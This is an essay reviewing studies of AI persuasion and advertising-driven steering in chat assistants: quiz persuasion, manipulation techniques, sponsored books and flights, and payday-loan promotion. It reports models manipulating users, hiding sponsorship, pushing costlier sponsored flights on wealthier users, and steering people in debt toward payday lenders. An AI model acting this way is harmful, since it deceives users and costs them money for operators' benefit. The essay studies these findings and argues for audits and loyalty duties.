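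Policy questions have no agreed correct answer, so the policy experiments can't show whether participants were better off for having changed their minds. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when participants chose the promoted answer.

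| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore helped more than the humans when it argued for the truth, and did more harm when it didn't. Since the two cases were equally likely, quiz takers with a human partner averaged the same 70.2% as people working alone, and those with Claude averaged about 68.8%. The difference is too small to mean much, but Claude was clearly no more useful overall, despite being more persuasive. A persuasive adviser's usefulness depends on how often its goal matches the user's.

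Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when it harmed them and raised it by 12 when it helped. People already got 70% right on their own, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Measured against that baseline, Claude's help reduced people's mistakes by about 40%, while its harm reduced their correct answers by about 20%.

Quiz takers became less trusting over the ten questions. On the first question, Claude persuaded people to choose its answer about 13 percentage points more often than humans did, and this lead shrank by about a point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who had once stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it also followed Claude's advice less afterwards, but a similar experience with a human partner made no difference. People may therefore learn to discount an AI's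 advice after they notice it arguing for a wrong answer.

In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning participants to a human or AI persuader.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's advantage to words of total conviction, such as "completely". The experiments with debaters and canvassers don't support this as a general explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce its lead.

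### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

The quiz separates good outcomes from bad ones, but an agent can reach either by acceptable or unacceptable methods. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied the methods and their results separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two food supplements.

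One version of the model was told to use manipulative techniques. Another had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model, so the study measures how much more the AI influenced people than biased text did.

A second language model checked the model's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. These rates are approximate because the checker, though about 95% accurate on clear examples, agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on harder ones. The eight techniques didn't include presenting one-sided facts, which some definitions count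 as manipulation when the listener expects balance.

To measure how well each version worked, the researchers looked at changes in participants' beliefs and choices. Their counts give these shares of people who started on the opposite side and switched:

| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
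| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used the techniques more than three times as often but changed only slightly more minds, and the three-point difference could be due to chance. The same was true in the investment conversations. In the supplement conversations, the difference was 14 points, which is too large to put down to chance. But participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic, and the researchers didn't count manipulative replies in those conversations.

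A count of manipulative replies is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a model has. But the results don't show that manipulation is ineffective, because even the version told to manipulate used none of the eight techniques in most of its replies, and the ordinary arguments in those replies may have changed people's minds. People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups or people's sources of information. These are also correlations, though, and a model might appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments.

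Effects on choices were smaller. About 40% of people who talked to either version about a policy agreed to sign a matching petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards, but neither version had a clear effect on donations. In the investment task, 62% and 60% of people who talked to the two versions staked part of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Neither version had a clear effect on choices about supplements. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so Akbulut and colleagues advise against assuming that a test in one country or on one topic applies to others.

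### What these experiments leave out

Most participants were paid volunteers. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. Those who would are probably more interested in the subject than most, and could be easier or harder to persuade.

The persuaders were also strangers who communicated only by text. A doctor or friend starts with trust that these persuaders lacked, and humans may gain more than an AI from a voice or a face. Models can speak too, so it's unclear whether moving to speech would narrow the gap. It would at least slow the AI down to a pace that listeners can follow.

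In most of the experiments, participants heard from only one persuader, whereas voters in an election may hear from both sides. The debate experiments described earlier suggest that hearing the opposing side can help people judge a claim.

Finally, the researchers told every persuader which position to defend. The results therefore show what a model can do when someone gives it a goal, but not how often the assistants people use every day have such goals. In shopping, the goal comes from the operator's interest in a sale, and experiments can also measure whether persuasion changes what people buy.

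## Shopping assistants paid to promote products

Salvi and colleagues divided the 2,012 readers in their bookshop experiment among five versions of the shop, with about 400 in each. One was an ordinary search page with sponsored titles at the top. In the second, a chat assistant showed a sponsored title first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the assistant had instructions to persuade readers to choose sponsored titles. One of these added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another told the assistant to hide what it was doing. The experiment used five models as the assistant, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ clearly between models.

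| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored title first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

One title in five was sponsored, so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference to how often readers chose sponsored books. Telling the assistant to persuade added 34 percentage points, so it led about a third of readers to choose a sponsored book instead of another book.

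The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of readers who faced open persuasion without labels reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored 80% of the time.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. The hidden version added only 14 percentage points to the 26.8% for neutral chat, while the share of readers who reported bias fell from 22.3% with open persuasion to 14.6%. An operator that cares only about immediate sales would therefore do better with open persuasion, since few readers notice open persuasion either.

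Salvi and colleagues also checked the conversations for eleven sales techniques. In the version with open persuasion, the assistant used superlatives and emotional language for almost every sponsored book and hardly ever for unsponsored ones. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book, and it more often tied the book to something the reader had said. It tended to describe unsponsored books flatly and added caveats to them far more often. Outright false claims were rare.

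The techniques most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. This association may not be causal, because the assistant chose its techniques in response to each reader. But it suggests that readers who want to spot the steering should look at how the assistant describes the unsponsored books.

### Were the readers worse off?

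After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant convinced readers rather than pressuring them, because readers who had given in to pressure would have taken the cash more often.

That is reasonable evidence against mere compliance, but weak evidence that readers got books they would enjoy. A reader decides whether to keep a book partly based on what the assistant told her, so a misleading pitch could raise the keep rate as easily as an accurate one. The test also shows only whether she values the book at more than $1. In the first bookshop example, the best-suited title was worth 6 to the reader and the sponsored one 3. If those values were in dollars, she would keep either book, and the test would not detect that the sponsored one was worth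 half as much to her.

The researchers then told readers which titles had been sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat and by about 5 points in each version with persuasion, but did not clearly change for the search page. Five points is roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a reaction against manipulation. Readers could also have been updating sensibly, since they had less reason to believe the praise once they learned that someone had paid for it.

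Nobody found out whether the readers liked their books, because the researchers never handed them out. They had planned to, but ran into logistical problems after collecting the data, so they paid each person who kept a book its retail price instead. Readers had expected real books when they chose, so the change didn't affect their choices.

Any loss to readers was probably small, because the researchers picked the sponsored titles at random from books the search had already matched to the reader's request. A real shop might serve readers worse by promoting high-margin books that few people want, or better by matching sponsored titles to each reader's tastes, which would also sell more of them. Participants weren't spending their own money, and buyers who are might be harder to steer.

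### A flight that costs twice as much

The harm is easier to measure when two products differ mainly in price. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models their flight-booking test, described earlier, in which a sponsored flight costs about twice as much as a comparable one. The system prompt asked models to favour the sponsoring airlines but did not require it, so they could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying an order.

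Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Most of these models are now at least a year old, so current assistants may have different rates, but the spread shows that the rate depends greatly on which model an operator chooses.

Models recommended the sponsored flight to apparently well-off users 64% of the time and to apparently poor ones 49% of the time, judging only from details such as occupation. To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

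log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / user's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × sponsored price)

Here α is the model's general tendency towards the sponsored flight, β is its weight on the user's loss and γ is its weight on the operator's commission. An extra cost of $750 is 1.5 times the wealth of a user with $500, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of a user with $200,000. Most models had a moderate or high α and responded to the user's loss, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

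In a replication published in May 2026, Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. It recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials for users with $500 and in 88% to 93% for users with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% barely changed its recommendations, which depended much more on whether the user could afford the flight.

Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time and left out the price about 21% of the time. By the definitions used earlier, the models withheld information rather than lied,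 and the missing facts mattered to someone about to buy a ticket.

### Payday loans

In another test by Wu and colleagues, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday loans are short-term loans with very high costs, and many borrowers take out one after another. Every model in this test except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude did so in at most 1% of trials, so a model can apply the instruction's condition and conclude that the loan wouldn't help.

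Maier and colleagues report even higher rates, at 958 of 1,000 trials with ten open-weight models and all 200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. But they counted any answer containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the answer warned against such loans. They inspected 30 answers and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 is too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 was a warning, warnings could make up as much as about 10% of the answers they counted. The true rates are probably still high, but the reported counts, including "all 200", may be too high.

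### Three ways to get the wrong number

The flight result also held up in the replication. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and all ten did so more often for well-off users. But Maier and colleagues' first attempt gave very different numbers because of three faults in how they processed the answers:

- They limited the language model that classified the answers to 64 tokens (word fragments). It spent them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program recorded every trial as unclear. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%.
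- Some models' answers arrived in a data field meant for reasoning. The program stored these answers as blank and never classified them.
- The classifier could see the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. It concluded that the user had been told about them, so the rate of concealed sponsorship came out at 3%, when the original study had found about 96%.

The first fault makes models look loyal to the user and the third makes them look candid, and neither produced an error message. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations also depended on the classifier. On the same 1,000 answers, it was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with an open-weight model and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who audits commercial assistants, whether a regulator or the operator, will need to check a sample by hand.

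### What labels do

Labeling products "Sponsored", the usual remedy for hidden advertising, did little in the bookshop. Labels and a warning lowered sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, but this difference could be due to chance, and the two figures come from experiments run a few weeks apart. Given the sampling error, labels might have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 percentage points or not at all. Even a 12-point reduction would be only about a third of the increase from persuasion.

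Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it, so disclosure left those people worse off.

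Only half of this appeared in the bookshop. The assistant used much the same techniques with or without labels, although it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But readers, like the people estimating coins, did not discount the advice enough. One reason may be that a label marks only the sponsored book, while the assistant did much of its steering by praising the others faintly. A reader who ignored everything it wrote about a labelled book would still have read three or four lukewarm descriptions of the other books.

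A more useful disclosure might tell the reader what the assistant has been instructed to do, such as talk her out of the unsponsored books. No one seems to have tested this. Such a disclosure would help only if the reader had another way to compare the books.

### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request for a flight. These are the rates at which models still recommended the sponsored one:

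| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, with nearly the same result whichever classifier the researchers used. The table may have contributed little, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone cut the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations to 2.4%. The table seems to have helped with GPT-4o, which still chose the sponsored flight in 13 of 100 trials with the rule alone and in none with the table.

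This remedy works best when the user can state what she wants in a sentence. The model has almost no discretion in choosing "the cheapest acceptable flight" but a great deal in choosing "the novel I'd enjoy most." Even in a table, it can call one novel "gripping" and another "slow in places." The user could ask for columns she can check, such as length, price and average rating, and for equal space for each book. This would at least make the descriptions equally long, though nobody has tested whether it would reduce the steering.

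The system prompt in these tests was only a suggestion, and an operator could also respond by making it an order or keeping the cheaper flight off the list. A user who suspects this can ask a rival's assistant, with the limits discussed earlier. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to meet this need, as they did for airfares, but such sites can have sponsors too. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that LendEDU presented rankings of financial products as objective when companies had paid for their positions.

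Maier and colleagues point out that education and comparison sites would do little for the user with money troubles. That user is asking for help, may need money the same day and cannot shop around.

### Keeping advertising out of the answer

A more thorough remedy is to let sponsors buy space next to the advice without letting them influence it. The bookshop experiment gives this some support. When the assistant put a sponsored title first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored book, not far above the 20% expected by chance.

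OpenAI has adopted this approach for ChatGPT. Besides keeping ads out of the answers, OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) not to sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and to always offer a way to avoid ads. Under the rules for its first tests, OpenAI showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18 and none near topics such as health and politics. The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

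Users also seem to prefer ads to be separate from the answer once they know they are ads. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inserted the same ad at four places in the same answer and asked people to compare the results. People liked the unlabeled ad best late in the answer, but when it was labeled they preferred it after the end and said they would be most likely to click it there. If real clicks follow the same pattern, an operator that labels its ads would lose little by moving them out of the answer. The experiment kept the rest of the answer fixed, so it doesn't test how people react to biased advice.

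It is hard to check that the separation between ads and answers holds. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users have no access to ChatGPT's training, so they can't tell whether its developers have tilted the answers towards a product. Ordinary quality tests might not reveal this either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to work ads into its answers lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about visible ads but would be weak evidence about influence that users don't notice. Readers in the bookshop study rated every chat version, including the manipulative ones, above the search page.

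Outside researchers could partly check whether ChatGPT favours advertisers in its answers. OpenAI lets free-tier users turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages, so researchers could put the same questions to free accounts with and without ads and compare how often advertisers' products appear in the answers. This would detect favouritism that depends on the account's settings, but not favouritism trained into the model for everyone.

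Separation also ends when the user clicks on an ad. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business. Users know whose agent it is, but readers in the labelled bookshop also knew which books were sponsored, and more than half still chose one. A sponsored agent may be less of a problem if people treat it as a salesman and go back to ChatGPT for advice. It is unclear whether they will keep the two apart, since both conversations start in the same app.

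### The case for advertising

Operators argue that advertising makes AI available to people who can't or won't pay for it. OpenAI says ads help fund the computing for its free and low-cost tiers, help people discover products, and help small businesses find customers. Anyone who objects to ads can avoid them by paying for a plan without ads or accepting fewer free messages.

EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying that ad revenue reached that rate just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Spread over the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, that is only $2.50 per person per year. By comparison, the Go plan cost $8 a month in the United States when it launched. Most people would probably accept some labelled ads in return for a useful free assistant, and a ban on advertising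 would hurt poorer users the most.

This is a good argument for showing ads beside the answer, but a much weaker one for letting advertisers pay to influence the answer itself. A user who follows one recommendation to a sponsored flight loses at least $500, as much as 200 years of advertising revenue at $2.50 a year. Wu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims advertising widens access must also account for how much worse the advice becomes.

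Operators that sell placement may find it hard to avoid selling persuasion too. Persuasion sold more than twice as many sponsored books as placement did, so sponsors would presumably pay more for it. An operator that keeps its answers independent gives up that extra revenue in return for trust that it could lose later. If a competitor sells influence and users can't tell, the honest operator forgoes the revenue without getting credit for its honesty. This is the commitment problem from the first bookshop example, and it gives an operator that intends to keep its promise a reason to welcome outside audits.

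### A duty of loyalty

The law already imposes a duty of loyalty on lawyers, trustees and some others who could profit at their clients' expense. They must put the client's interests ahead of their own, and they generally may not profit from a conflict of interest without the client's informed consent. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data, which he called "information fiduciaries". A comparable duty for AI assistants would forbid operators to let payments change the assistant's advice, even if they disclosed the payments.

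Such a duty would cover cases that labels don't. Recommending a $1,300 flight over a comparable $600 one would breach it, as would sending someone in debt to a payday lender for a fee. Existing law covers less. The FTC can act against deceptive advertising, which may include undisclosed sponsorship, but a clear label would often be enough to comply. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques applies only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

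In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that the directors of a company funded by advertising already owe duties to its shareholders, which would conflict with a duty to users. This is less of a problem if the duty to users is narrow. A company can sell ads next to an answer and still keep payments from affecting the answer, but a general duty to serve users' best interests could be incompatible with its whole business.

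A second problem is deciding who owes the duty. Customers expect a bookshop's assistant, like a human bookseller, to sell the shop's books, and it would be odd to require it to recommend a rival shop. The case for imposing the duty is stronger for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people consult about health, money and work as they might consult a professional. A shop's assistant that describes itself as independent should probably owe the duty too.

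Operators also couldn't meet the duty just by instructing the assistant to be loyal to the customer, so a regulator would have to look at what it recommends. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases above 90% of the time. In the replication, a similar instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 45% to 26%.

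For that, it could measure commercial influence as Qiu and Mei define it, by running thousands of conversations through the random-sponsorship test described earlier. The test works even for novels, where nobody can say which book was right for a reader. If the assistant recommends sponsored titles 61% of the time when one in five is sponsored, it isn't choosing for the reader, even if each recommendation looks good on its own.
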